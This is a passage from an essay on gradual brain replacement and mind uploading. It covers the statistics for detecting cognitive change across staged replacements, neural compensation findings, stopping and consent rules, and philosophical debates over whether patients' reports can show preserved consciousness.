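The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. Detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about 3,100 sessions, or more than eight years of daily testing for a single step, while detecting a shift of 0.2 takes 196 sessions.

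| Replacements so far | Total loss, in deviations | Sessions to detect it against the baseline | Sessions to detect the latest loss against the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | about 3,100 | at least 3,100 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 196 | at least 3,100 |
| 20 | 1 | 8 | at least 3,100 |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | at least 3,100 |

Doctors can do better still by looking for a trend. With just one session after each replacement, they would have an 80% chance of detecting this steady decline after about 21 replacements, when the patient had lost roughly one standard deviation. They wouldn't know which components had caused it and couldn't restore the tissue they had already removed, but most of the original brain would still be there.

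These figures assume that doctors know the baseline exactly. If they measured it in 50 sessions, their estimate has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, and no amount of later testing would give them an 80% chance of detecting a shift smaller than about 0.4. They can't add baseline sessions after replacing the first piece of brain, so they couldn't correct a baseline measured in too few.

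Comparisons with a fixed baseline also have to allow for ordinary change. If ageing lowers a score by 0.1 deviations a year, the score will fall by about 0.2 over 100 weekly operations and 1.9 over 1,000. Doctors could estimate this decline from people of the same age who have had no operations. Practice raises scores and could hide a loss, so patients should repeat the tests until their scores level off before doctors record the baseline, and take new versions afterwards.

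### Showing that nothing has changed

If a patient takes a test four times after a replacement and the scores do not differ significantly from the baseline, that is weak evidence of success. Even if the component had lowered the score by half a standard deviation, four sessions would fail to detect the drop about 83% of the time. With an ordinary significance test, a bad component is more likely to pass when less data is collected.

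In equivalence testing, doctors presume that a new component has changed the person too much unless the data show otherwise. They first choose a margin, the largest change they would accept. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the true change and pass the component only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Drug regulators use the same method to decide whether a generic drug matches the original.

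In the table below, the average score has dropped by 0.1 deviations in every case and the margin is 0.5.

| Sessions | 90% interval for the true change | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.65 to +0.45 | No significant difference | Fails to show equivalence |
| 100 | −0.26 to +0.06 | No significant difference | Shows equivalence |
| 1,000 | −0.15 to −0.05 | Significant difference | Shows equivalence |

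In the last row the component has almost certainly changed the patient, but by less than the patient agreed to accept.

If a component causes no change, doctors need about 8.6/δ² sessions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence on one test within a margin of δ standard deviations. That is 34 sessions for a margin of 0.5, and 214 for 0.2. But the component has to pass every test in the battery. With 20 independent tests and a margin of 0.5, it would have only about a 1% chance of passing them all after 34 sessions. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 70 sessions.

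The margin has to apply to the total change since the baseline. If doctors divided a margin of 0.5 deviations equally among 100 replacements, each replacement would have a margin of 0.005 and need more than 340,000 sessions. Applying the whole margin to the total change is much more practical, and it slows the transfer as the patient approaches the limit because more sessions are needed. A patient who had already lost 0.4 deviations would need about 620 sessions to show that they were still within 0.5.

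### How the rest of the brain can hide a bad component

A steady score doesn't prove that a component works, because the rest of the brain may have taken over its job. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced part of the parietal cortex on one side of the brain in four monkeys. Two of the monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and the other two judged which of two flashes came first. In the first 100 trials, all four were biased against choosing the side opposite the silenced area. In most sessions the bias had nearly disappeared by 500 trials, although the neurons were still silent.

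Doctors who tested such a patient in the afternoon might therefore find nothing wrong. But when the researchers offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side at the end of the experiment, both still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side. Their brains had compensated for one task but not the other, which is a good reason to include tasks that the patient hasn't been practising.

Compensation can be even faster. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small groups of motion-sensitive neurons in two monkeys. The effect on the monkeys' choices faded over tens of minutes. It was largely absent when the moving image lasted longer than 350 milliseconds, so a test with long, easy images would have missed it from the beginning.

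Slow damage gives the brain more time to adjust. Low-grade gliomas are brain tumours that typically widen by only 2 to 4 millimetres a year, according to *Brain Plasticity Profiling as a Key Support to Therapeutic Decision-Making*. *Molecular Foundations of Neuroplasticity in Brain Tumours* reports that the brain recruits distant areas much more efficiently around slow-growing tumours than after sudden injuries. Surgeons can sometimes see this adjustment when they map the brain during an operation, using electrical stimulation to briefly disable one spot at a time. *Neuroplasticity* describes patients in whom some spots that were essential during a first operation were no longer essential during a second.

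Experimenters have also compared sudden and staged damage. In *A Search for the Spatial Engram Within the Frontal Lobes of Monkeys* (1972), Butters, Pandya and colleagues removed the same strip of frontal cortex from ten monkeys, five in a single operation and the other five in four operations three weeks apart. In one task, a monkey saw food placed in one of two wells and had to choose the right well after a five-second delay. All five monkeys in the staged group learned the task, but only three of the others did. The staged group made fewer errors overall, even though the repeated surgery had accidentally damaged more of the surrounding cortex.

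Recovery was incomplete on the hardest task, in which the monkeys had to alternate between left and right. Four of the five monkeys in each group failed to relearn it within 1,000 trials, although the four in the staged group were still improving.

These results complicate gradual replacement. Spacing the operations weeks apart is probably easier on the patient, but it also gives the brain time to compensate for a component that does nothing. Butters and colleagues' monkeys recovered without any replacement components. If each monkey had received a useless one, a tester might have credited the component with the recovery.

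Fight Aging!'s *Towards Progressive Replacement of the Aging Neocortex* describes Jean Hébert's plan to renew the cortex with young tissue, which benefits from the brain's ability to compensate for removed tissue. But in a transfer to a computer, surgeons will eventually remove the compensating tissue too, and a component modelled on that tissue would copy the altered brain rather than the original.

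A hidden fault may appear many steps after the operation that caused it. Monkeys have two brain areas that can each start a rapid eye movement, one in the frontal cortex and one in the midbrain. *Methods matter* explains that losing either area causes only a temporary problem, while losing both causes a lasting one. If doctors replaced both areas with useless components, one at step 12 and the other at step 40, the patient would seem fine until step 40, and the doctors would probably look for only one fault.

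Doctors also can't count on more time to solve the problem. In *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions*, two macaques lost an area on the left side of the brain and, about seven months later, the matching area on the right. They recovered only weakly in the 12 weeks after the second operation.

Redundancy in the brain could make early success misleading. As a simplified example, suppose that either of two regions can support each of 1,000 functions, that surgeons replace the regions in random order, and that 10% of the replacements are useless. The patient loses a function only when both of its regions have useless replacements. The expected number of lost functions is 1,000 × (0.1 × 0.5)², or 2.5, halfway through the transfer and 10 at the end. Three quarters of the expected losses therefore occur in the second half, although the later replacements are no worse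 than the earlier ones.

### Silencing the tissue without replacing it

Moravec's patient needed a second button that silences the tissue without replacing it, and doctors need the same control for every test in the battery. Let A be the patient's normal score, B the score with the tissue silenced, and C the score with the tissue silenced and the component connected. The share of the loss that the component restores is

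(C − B) / (A − B).

If A is 100, B is 80 and C is 98, the component has restored 90% of what the patient lost. But if B is 99, even a high C is almost no evidence that the component works. The doctors then need a harder test, a larger piece of tissue or an earlier measurement. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments on the same area found little or no effect partly because they silenced less of it, so the problem will be worse for smaller pieces.

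A test that shows no loss does not prove that the tissue is useless. Jeurissen and colleagues make the same point about their own field, and note that small strokes often go unnoticed until enough of them accumulate. Doctors who found B equal to A and removed the tissue might be causing the equivalent of a series of small strokes.

The timing of the control also matters because, according to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, losses are usually most severe soon after silencing begins. Repeating the control may also make it less sensitive. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, researchers silenced a frontal area on one side in eight mice, for only a second at a time and on randomly chosen trials. The mice had trouble moving their eyes to the opposite side on the first day but not on later days. Doctors may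 therefore get only one good measurement of B for each task.

Silencing tissue can also exaggerate its role. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird experiment in which silencing one area disrupted behaviour only because it upset activity in a downstream area. The behaviour returned once the downstream area had readjusted. A replacement component could prevent this disruption merely by sending a steady stream of spikes, and would then seem to have restored an ability that the original tissue never provided.

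For this reason, doctors should also try a dummy component that fires at the right average rate but with the wrong timing. If the dummy restores the score as well as the real component does, the test can't show that the component sends the right signals. The constant that researchers substituted for the simulated fly's mushroom body was in effect a dummy that passed its test.

Silencing a brain area gives the clearest results when other areas can't compensate. *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex* reports that silencing part of the primary visual cortex more than doubled the contrast or other difference that monkeys needed to perform a visual task. Comparable experiments on higher visual areas had changed such thresholds by about 5%. The comparison is rough because the methods differed, but the primary visual cortex is indispensable for these tasks. One argument for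 replacing such areas first is that doctors could tell whether the components worked. However, if a component failed, the patient's other brain areas couldn't make up for it.

Doctors could also look for compensation in the remaining tissue. *The Temporal Pattern of a Lesion Modulates the Functional Network Topology* describes how damage in one place changes activity in distant regions, even in the opposite hemisphere. If the patient's scores stay the same but distant areas become more active than at baseline, those areas may be doing the component's work.

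### When to continue, reverse or stop

No one has published an agreed rule for deciding whether a patient is ready for the next replacement, but the controls and statistics above suggest one.

| Stage | What the doctors do | When they may go on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first operation | Record the baseline and put a margin for every test in writing | The patient accepts the margins |
| Before each replacement | Silence the tissue briefly | At least one score clearly drops |
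| Component in control, tissue alive but idle | Test on the first day and throughout a fixed waiting period | Every score is equivalent to the original baseline |
| End of the waiting period | Switch the component off briefly, with the tissue still idle | The score drops about as much as it did when they silenced the tissue |
| Removal of the tissue | Repeat the whole battery | Every score is still equivalent to the baseline |

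Switching the component off at the end of the waiting period would test whether the brain had learned to manage without it. If switching it off lowered the person's score at first but no longer does, the function may have moved elsewhere in the brain, and the good results from the waiting period may have little to do with the component. The check is imperfect because the brain can have a backup even when the component works.

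The waiting period has to be longer than the slowest process the doctors want to check. After someone learns something, the brain keeps stabilising and reorganising the memory for weeks or longer, which neuroscientists call consolidation. A patient with a faulty component might remember a new face the next day but forget it within a month. Doctors could check for this by teaching the patient new faces and facts once the component was in control, then testing a different set of them after a day, a week and a month.

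Seventy daily sessions for each of 100 replacements would take about 19 years. Doctors could reasonably wait longest after the first few replacements and after any that introduce a new type of component, since these are the most likely to expose a mistake that many components share. They could shorten later waits, but would then learn less about faults specific to one region.

The confidence interval also helps the doctors decide whether to reverse the replacement. If it lies entirely inside the margin, the component passes. If it lies entirely outside, the doctors should switch back to the tissue. If it crosses the edge, they should leave the tissue in place and collect more data. They must also decide in advance how many times to look at the results, because anyone who keeps testing until the answer is favourable will sometimes get it by luck. If the patient has seizures or suddenly loses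 an important ability, the doctors should switch back immediately, without waiting for statistics.

Doctors also need a rule to limit false alarms. If they reversed a replacement whenever any of 20 independent tests showed a significant change at the 5% level, they would have a 64% chance of rejecting a perfect component. Requiring the same test to show a change again in a fresh set of sessions would reduce that chance to about 5%.

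Once surgeons have removed the tissue, they can reprogram the component but can't reverse the replacement. The main protection then is to make no further replacements. Doctors should stop if an important ability has declined by the full margin allowed, if no component for the next region can pass its tests, or if the patient no longer wants to continue. A person with a third of their brain replaced might live well for decades, provided that someone maintained the components. A plan that treated stopping there as a failure would put pressure on everyone involved to continue.

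### Who decides if the patient's judgment may have changed?

The patient would normally decide whether to continue. But a component might affect how they weigh risks, how much they trust their doctors or how confident they feel. Fetsch and colleagues' monkeys could choose a small but certain reward when they were unsure about a decision. Strongly suppressing the motion neurons shifted these choices much as it shifted the monkeys' judgments of direction, as if the image itself had changed. A patient might similarly feel confident in whatever a component distorts. Whether patients' reports track conscious experience is a separate question.

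Patients may also have reasons to hide a problem. Someone who has waited years for the transfer might try to appear healthier than they are. Linssen and Koene note that psychologists can design tests to detect exaggeration and inconsistent answers. Such tests would help, but they wouldn't show whether a sincere wish to continue came from the patient's old values.

Before the first operation, the patient could write down the margins, the conditions for stopping and the names of people who may stop the transfer. A sensible rule would require both the patient and an independent panel to agree before surgeons removed any tissue, but let either stop the process. Stopping should be easier than continuing because a patient who stops too early can usually resume later, but can't get removed tissue back. The company that makes the components should not be on the panel. Linssen and Koene also want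 the law to settle who is liable for defects in an emulation, and the same would apply to a single component.

While the tissue is still alive, doctors can ask the patient the same questions with the component in control and then with the tissue in control. If the answers differ on whether to proceed, surgeons shouldn't remove the tissue. This checks only the newest component, since the earlier replacements affect both sets of answers. To check the earlier replacements, the panel would have to compare the patient's choices, such as how much risk to accept for a given benefit, with the patient's choices at baseline.

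People's values also change for good reasons, and living with a partly artificial brain might be one of them. Linssen and Koene expect a complete upload to change someone's personality and desires, simply because their circumstances would change so radically. They suggest testing soon after the transfer, before the person has had time to adapt. In a staged transfer, early tests would help separate a component's direct effects from the effects of the patient's later thoughts about it, but doctors would still need later tests to find faults that appear slowly.

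The hardest case is a patient who fails the tests but likes the result. Suppose a component makes an anxious woman calm, her scores fall outside the margin she chose, and she refuses to have the replacement reversed. Her written instructions call for reversal, but following them would mean operating on or reprogramming a person who objects and may be fully able to reason. The panel could let her keep the component but refuse to approve further replacements. The surgeons would leave the rest of her brain, including the idle tissue, in place in case she changed her mind.

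## What the subject's own report can show about consciousness

The checks described so far measure what a patient can do, remember and choose. They do not show whether the patient still has experiences, or whether red still looks the way it used to. Asking the patient cannot settle these questions if the component is perfect, because speech is one of the brain's outputs. If a component sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the original tissue would have sent, the muscles of the patient's mouth receive the same commands as before, and the patient says the same words. The patient will therefore report "I feel no difference" whether or not their experience has changed.

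A report shifts the odds that experience has survived by the ratio

P(report | experience kept) / P(report | experience lost).

If a replacement component perfectly reproduces the function of the original part, the subject is equally likely to report being conscious whether or not consciousness has been preserved, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who started at even odds that it had been preserved would still be at even odds after a thousand such reports.

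Real components won't be perfect, so asking the patient is still worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients complain 80% of the time when a component's outputs are wrong and 5% of the time when they are right. If a patient doesn't complain, the odds that the outputs are right rise by a factor of 0.95/0.20, or nearly five. But this evidence about the outputs is also evidence about experience only if a component with the right outputs preserves experience, and philosophers disagree about whether it does.

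### Fading qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the best-known argument that function determines qualia. It defends the "principle of organizational invariance", the principle that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious brain has the same experiences. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on the inputs. Sharing a brain's functional organisation is close to the strict definition of emulating it, so if the principle is true, a perfect emulation of a conscious brain would be conscious.

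The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious person has the same functional organisation but no experiences.
2. Engineers could get from the person to the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. The organisation never changes, so the behaviour doesn't either.
3. Experience is present at the start and absent at the end, so it must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.
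4. It is implausible that experience vanishes at a single step. One neuron, or in a finer version a few molecules, would switch off a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature contains a jump like that.
5. It is also implausible that experience fades.
6. The copy is therefore probably conscious after all.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching a basketball game. Joe sees tepid pink where he would once have seen bright red, and hears the crowd as a distant rumble. Yet he praises the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, because his brain is organised exactly as it was before. He is awake, attentive and rational, but wrong about almost everything he is experiencing. Experience also fades in ordinary life, for instance when people fall asleep, but then their abilities fade too. Chalmers finds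 it very unlikely that a person's judgements could differ from their experience as completely as Joe's do.

He offers this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. It relies on the observation that rational people who pay attention are roughly right about their own experience. But all the people observed had brains made of neurons, and the evidence that they were right consists largely of their own reports. Whether the same holds for someone whose brain is half silicon is close to the question at issue.

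### Dancing qualia

A silicon brain might instead have different experiences, seeing blue where the original saw red. Chalmers has a second argument for this case.

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of you sees blue where you see red.
2. Replace your brain in ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes can't add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one step must change the experience noticeably.
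3. Build the silicon circuit for that step and install it beside the tissue, with a switch that decides which of the two drives the rest of the brain.
4. Each time someone flips the switch, your experience jumps between the two colours.
5. Your organisation is the same in both positions, so you notice nothing, even if you are paying full attention.
6. This is very hard to believe, so the copy probably sees red.

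The set-up is essentially Moravec's button. Chalmers limits each step to about a tenth of the brain because swapping half of it might create a new person, who couldn't be expected to notice a change. He allows a few exceptions, such as differences too slight for anyone to notice.

Chalmers says that nobody needs to run the experiment, since the subject will certainly report that nothing changed. He adds that this report would make the subject even more convinced, and that the evidence would be hard to dispute. The first remark is right, but it undermines the second, because a result that both sides predict can't favour either.

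The subject may also miss the change because it affects their memories. To notice it, they have to compare the present experience with a remembered one. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, suggests that a simulated brain's experience might have a different "texture" from a living brain's. The simulated brain would replay its old memories in the new texture, so it would have no record of how things used to feel. In the dancing case, nine tenths of the brain is untouched, so this explanation works only if remembering a colour uses the same circuit as seeing it.

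### Could consciousness become indeterminate?

In the newest reply to the fading argument, *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) rejects the choice between fading and vanishing. Mogensen starts from the view that an experience is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that the pattern must occur in neurons. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear whether it still counts as brain activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze statue, but it remains a statue of Aristotle throughout.

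On this view, Joe never sees tepid pink. It is indeterminate whether he is having his original, vivid experience, and he is definitely not having any other. He therefore isn't a clearly conscious person who is wrong about his experience, so he isn't an exception to the regularity Chalmers relies on.

Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. They would have to accept that experience vanishes at a single step, which Mogensen argues isn't absurd. If someone repeatedly writes a sentence about bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes stay just as bright, until there is no sentence at all. Experience might likewise keep its full content until whatever carries it fails.

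The order of replacement is a problem for Mogensen. If surgeons first replace all the neurons that handle vision, one would expect the patient to lose only visual experience and to be badly wrong about what they were experiencing. To avoid this, Mogensen has to assume that no part of the brain's activity is conscious except as part of the whole. That assumption is controversial, and it matters here because a realistic staged transfer would replace regions rather than scattered neurons. If the assumption is false, the patient might lose visual experience at an early step and still read an eye chart perfectly.

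Mogensen also describes an objection by the philosopher Ned Block. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because Joe's brain has the same organisation as a healthy one. But Joe's ability to judge his own experience fails completely, which sounds like a disorder. Defining health by functional organisation alone assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove.

### Searle's patient who cannot speak up

John Searle, a philosopher who doubted that running a program could produce a mind, imagined how gradual replacement might feel to the patient. Chalmers quotes the passage from Searle's 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. As silicon replaces more of the brain, the patient's experience shrinks while their behaviour stays the same. When doctors hold up a red object, the patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me."

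Unlike Joe, this patient knows exactly what is happening but can't tell anyone. Chalmers replies that the horrified thoughts would have nowhere to occur. The remaining neurons are doing the same thing they did when the patient was content, and Searle didn't think the silicon was having the thoughts. Unless thoughts can change independently of the brain, a change from enjoying a game to silent panic requires a change in how some part of the brain works.

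This reply seems sound, and it suggests a practical check. If a patient were panicking while speaking calmly, activity in the living tissue should differ from the baseline, and doctors could look for that difference. A perfect component leaves this activity unchanged, so the check would be most useful with imperfect components, which might remove both an ability and the means to report its loss. The check can rule out a hidden protest but not a case like Joe's, because he has nothing to protest about.

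### The reply from integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, ties consciousness to physical structure. It assigns every system a number, Φ (phi), that measures how much the parts influence one another as a whole while keeping distinct roles. A network whose signals run only forwards has a Φ of zero, even if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs as a network with feedback. The brain has many feedback loops. In an ordinary digital computer, each transistor depends on only a few others, so under the theory the machine counts as many tiny systems with very low Φ, whatever program it runs. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch concluded that even a synapse-by-synapse simulation of a brain would experience nothing.

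Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, applies integrated information theory to gradual replacement. In his scenario, tiny devices at each neuron send its inputs to an external computer and pass the computer's output back to the brain. Once two connected neurons are both simulated, the computer takes over the connection between them. Φ falls as the physical feedback loops disappear, and according to the theory consciousness fades with it, which Chalmers found implausible.

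Engineers carrying out a staged transfer would want to do this because it would require fewer physical interfaces. If the theory is right, the choice of hardware could matter more than any test result. Physical circuits wired like the original tissue might preserve an experience that would be lost if the same model ran on an ordinary computer, and the patient would give the same report in both cases.

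To challenge Tononi's integrated information theory, Shanahan imagines secretly replacing Tononi's brain with a digital simulation and then showing him the scan. The replaced Tononi can doubt the scan, deny that he is conscious, or give up his view that a digital simulation can't be conscious. Shanahan expects him to do the last. The original Tononi would have to say that the replaced one is wrong to think he is conscious. But the same chain of causes led both men to believe they are conscious, and a high Φ played no part in it, so it is hard to see why the original's certainty is better founded. Shanahan admits that the same difficulty affects the view that consciousness depends on function, because people can't observe their brain's functional organisation either.

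In another version, someone switches Tononi to the simulation, tortures him, and switches him back to living neurons that now hold the updated memories. According to the theory, nobody felt any pain. The restored Tononi will still complain bitterly, because his memories are the same as if his neurons had been working throughout. The same would be true of any substitution test that passes its memories on to the living tissue. If doctors switched a patient back and asked what the component was like, the patient would remember ordinary experience whether or not there had been any.

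Shanahan then offers Tononi $10,000 to go through it again, with the memory erased before he is switched back, and predicts that not even a convinced supporter of the theory would agree. That prediction is probably right, but a refusal would be weak evidence of what the supporter believes, because even someone 90% sure of the theory could sensibly refuse a 10% chance of real torture.

### Does consciousness depend on the physical process itself?

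Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, ties consciousness even more closely to its material. Wang contrasts ordinary software, which can move to a new machine when the old one breaks, with "mortal" computation, which ends when its physical basis does. Mortal computation needs a constant flow of energy, depends on settings that one particular piece of matter acquired through its history, and wears out irreversibly. Wang finds all three features in consciousness. For example, the brain uses much less energy under deep anaesthesia.

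On this view, no chip could be fully equivalent to a neuron. A neuron does its job because its electrical properties, its molecules, the nearby glial cells and the blood supply work together. A chip might match the neuron's spikes for a while but not its long-term regulation. Ordinary cell repair also replaces the brain's matter, but Wang regards that as different because the living system does it itself, whereas surgeons would break the process up and rebuild it from outside.

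The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a chip can't match a neuron's long-term regulation. This is a prediction about function, and tests that last long enough could confirm or refute it. It doesn't conflict with Chalmers's principle, which covers only systems whose organisation matches. The second claim is that experience would be missing even if the function matched, and Wang's evidence for it is weak. Anaesthesia lowers the brain's energy use, but it also disrupts communication between the thalamus and the cortex, so it can't show which of the two matters. Computers also consume energy and wear out. This claim therefore rests mostly on Wang's second feature, a physical history that can't be transferred, and no report from the patient could show whether consciousness requires it.

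### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed using gradual replacement to test whether silicon can support consciousness. *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes and criticises the test. Doctors replace a small area of the brain with silicon while the subject attends to their own experience. If the subject reports that some part of that experience has gone, the process stops. Otherwise, the doctors replace the next part. If the whole brain becomes silicon without any reported loss, Schneider would count that as good evidence that the result is conscious.

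In Schneider's test, each replacement has to be smaller than any area that a leading theory treats as the seat of consciousness, so that losses would appear gradually in someone still able to notice them. One failure would prove little, since the wiring might be at fault, and it would take a long run of failures to conclude that silicon was the problem. Schneider also doubts that chips will ever match neurons at the finest scale, so her test is for components that perform the brain's functions somewhat differently, a case Chalmers's argument doesn't cover.

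Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test has an "audience problem". People who already trust a fully silicon person who says "I'm still conscious" don't need the test. People who distrust that report have similar reason to distrust the person one step earlier, who is almost the same and says the same thing, and the same goes for the person before that. If they think genuine introspection is always accurate, they should doubt whether the later patients are introspecting at all. If they think introspection can go wrong, they have no reason to think it goes right in a brain full of chips.

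They illustrate this with a deliberately simple model. Suppose that one part of the brain checks on experience by sending queries to other parts, and that a chip replaces region B, which normally produces the feeling of thirst. The chip copies B's signals, so it answers queries as B would. The patient carefully and sincerely concludes that they still feel thirsty, and would conclude the same even if the chip produced no feeling. A post reproduced on downes.ca makes the same objection to the fading qualia argument, since anyone who distrusts the final silicon copy's reports also has reason to distrust those of Joe, the argument's partly replaced subject.

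Schneider considers "sham" chips, designed to send false signals of consciousness, but thinks they are unlikely. Ordinary engineering could produce the same false signals without anyone intending to deceive. If a patient says colours look dull and engineers adjust the component until the complaint stops, they may have restored the colours or only removed the complaint. They would do better to tune the component against recordings from the tissue it replaces and keep the patient's comments as a separate check. The patient's first report, before any adjustment, is the most informative.

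Udell and Schwitzgebel point out that the test has a more modest use. A complete replacement might behave like the original while working differently inside, and replacing one part at a time could reveal that. Some theories hold that consciousness depends on this intermediate level of organisation, and their supporters would learn something if the subject passed. Schneider herself favours using several tests, according to Daily Nous' *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*.

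### Patients who deny being blind or paralysed

A sincere report can be badly wrong, as some patients with brain damage show. In Anton syndrome, usually the result of damage to the visual areas on both sides of the brain, people who can't see insist that they can. They describe the room incorrectly and blame their mistakes on poor light. Some people whose left arm is paralysed after a stroke in the right hemisphere say that the arm is fine. Asked to lift it, they may claim that they just did, or that they don't feel like it. The damage seems to have destroyed both the ability and the means of noticing its loss.

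Mogensen asks why an unnoticed loss of visual experience in Joe should be so much harder to accept than Anton syndrome, which actually happens. Chalmers answers that patients who deny their blindness are no longer forming beliefs normally, while Joe reasons as well as anyone. People with Anton syndrome have also lost visual function. They walk into furniture, so anyone can discover that their reports are false, whereas Joe would walk around it and could thread a needle. Anton syndrome therefore shows that sincere reports can be false, but not that experience can disappear while every function remains. It isn't even certain that all these patients lack visual experience, because some may be mistaking vivid mental images for sight.

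In a staged transfer, a faulty component in an area that monitors the rest of the brain could stop the patient from noticing faults elsewhere, including in components installed later. Surgeons who want to rely on the patient's reports should replace those areas late, and should test the patient's eyesight even when the patient reports seeing perfectly well.

### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

Masataka Watanabe, of the University of Tokyo, agrees that no outside observation can reveal consciousness in a machine, but he believes he has found a way round this problem. In *Creating Conscious Machines* (Watanabe, 2024), he proposes connecting the machine to a human brain and "seeing for ourselves". The plan is still theoretical.

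Engineers would start by building a network of simulated spiking neurons, with wiring taken from electron microscope images of a dead person's brain. They would then train it, for example on a lifetime's worth of video, and give it a virtual body if it needed one. The result would be two artificial hemispheres with what Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* calls "neutral consciousness", meaning consciousness that belongs to nobody in particular. According to a University of Tokyo page, researchers would first check how well the network recognises what it sees and whether its activity is as noisy as a mammal's.

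Surgeons would then cut the three bundles of fibres that join the hemispheres: the corpus callosum and the smaller anterior and posterior commissures. They would slide a thin chip into the cut, with electrodes on both faces and a coating of living tissue onto which the severed axons could regrow. The chip would have to read from and write to every fibre needed to join the two streams of consciousness, far more fibres than any existing implant can handle. Watanabe hoped in 2022 that such a chip might exist within 20 years. He told the interviewer Tada (2022) that he would try the procedure on animals first and eventually on himself.

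Each hemisphere processes the opposite half of the visual field. A subject with a living left hemisphere connected to an artificial right one would look straight ahead and notice whether they could see the left half of the scene. If they saw both halves as a single scene, Watanabe would conclude that the artificial hemisphere was conscious and that its consciousness had joined the subject's own.

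Memories would come next. As the subject recalled events, either naturally or because electrodes stimulated the living hemisphere, the artificial one would recall them at the same time and store its own copy. In the full transfer, each living hemisphere would have an artificial partner. When the living hemispheres died, consciousness is supposed to continue in the two artificial ones, which engineers would then join.

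Unlike the staged replacements described earlier, this procedure replaces a whole hemisphere at a time. Nobody compares the artificial hemisphere with the one it replaces, because it starts out as a generic brain. Memories that the subject never recalls would presumably not be transferred.

### Does the hemisphere test escape the problem?

An ordinary visual implant couldn't show whether a machine has experience, because the living visual cortex that receives the camera's signals may produce all of the experience itself. Watanabe designed his interface between a living hemisphere and an artificial one to rule this out. It carries only what the natural fibres between hemispheres carry, which he thinks is too little for one hemisphere to rebuild the other's detailed picture. Each hemisphere of an intact brain must therefore produce its own half of the view, an arrangement he calls "master-master".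 If the subject sees the artificial hemisphere's half in full detail, the living hemisphere can't be producing it, so the experience must arise in the machine.

It is hard to explain how the subject would find out that the machine is conscious. Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, accepts that if the machine is conscious, it should be possible to show it two objects that look different to the subject even though the interface sends the living hemisphere the same signals for both. He describes this as "clearly violating the law of physics", but thinks it probably happens in ordinary brains too.

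Suppose the living left hemisphere does the talking. What it says depends on its own state and the signals that reach it. If the signals differ for the two objects, an unconscious machine could send those same signals and produce the same report. If they don't differ, the left hemisphere can't say which object is there, however vivid the experience in the other hemisphere. In either case, the report can't show whether the machine is conscious.

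Watanabe might reply that he cares about what he would see for himself, not what he would tell other people, but he would still have to judge that he was seeing the whole scene. If that judgement forms in the living hemisphere, it depends on the same signals as the report. If it forms partly in the machine, it relies on the introspection of a system whose consciousness is in doubt, as in the chip test. The living hemisphere might also be wrong about how much detail it sees, as people with Anton syndrome are.

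The test improves on asking someone with an ordinary visual implant. If the interface really carries too little information to rebuild a picture, living tissue is less likely to be producing the experience. It remains unclear whether an unconscious machine could lead the subject to believe they are having that experience.

The starting assumption, which comes from research on split-brain patients like those in Moravec's 1986 essay, is also open to question. In the vision tests that *phenomenal disunities in the split brain* describes, the patient looks at a fixed point while an image appears to one side for 100 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move, so only one hemisphere receives it. Roger Sperry concluded from such work that the two hemispheres have separate streams of consciousness. More recent studies, cited in *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from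 within* (2017), suggest divided perception but undivided consciousness, perhaps because connections deeper in the brain still link the two sides. If that is right, a hemisphere may not have a consciousness of its own to contribute, and Watanabe's machine would also lack the deeper connections.

Watanabe explains the apparent breach of physics by proposing that consciousness consists of chaotic fluctuations spreading across both hemispheres. He suggests testing this on animals with two living hemispheres by replacing the fibres between them with an interface that can filter out the fluctuations. If an animal could match images across the two halves of its visual field only while the filter was off, he would count that as strong support. A simpler explanation would be that the filter removed information the animal needed for the task, in which case the result would not show whether the fluctuations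 are conscious.

### Who would survive the procedure?

*Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics, considers a terminally ill patient, C, who goes through Watanabe's procedure and whose body is then buried. Even if everything works, it is hard to say whether C survives, and counting the minds at each stage shows why.

| Stage | Conscious beings |
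|---|---|
| Before the operation | One, C |
| Each living hemisphere has an artificial partner | Two, each half living and half artificial |
| The artificial hemispheres are joined to each other, and the living ones are left separate | Three |
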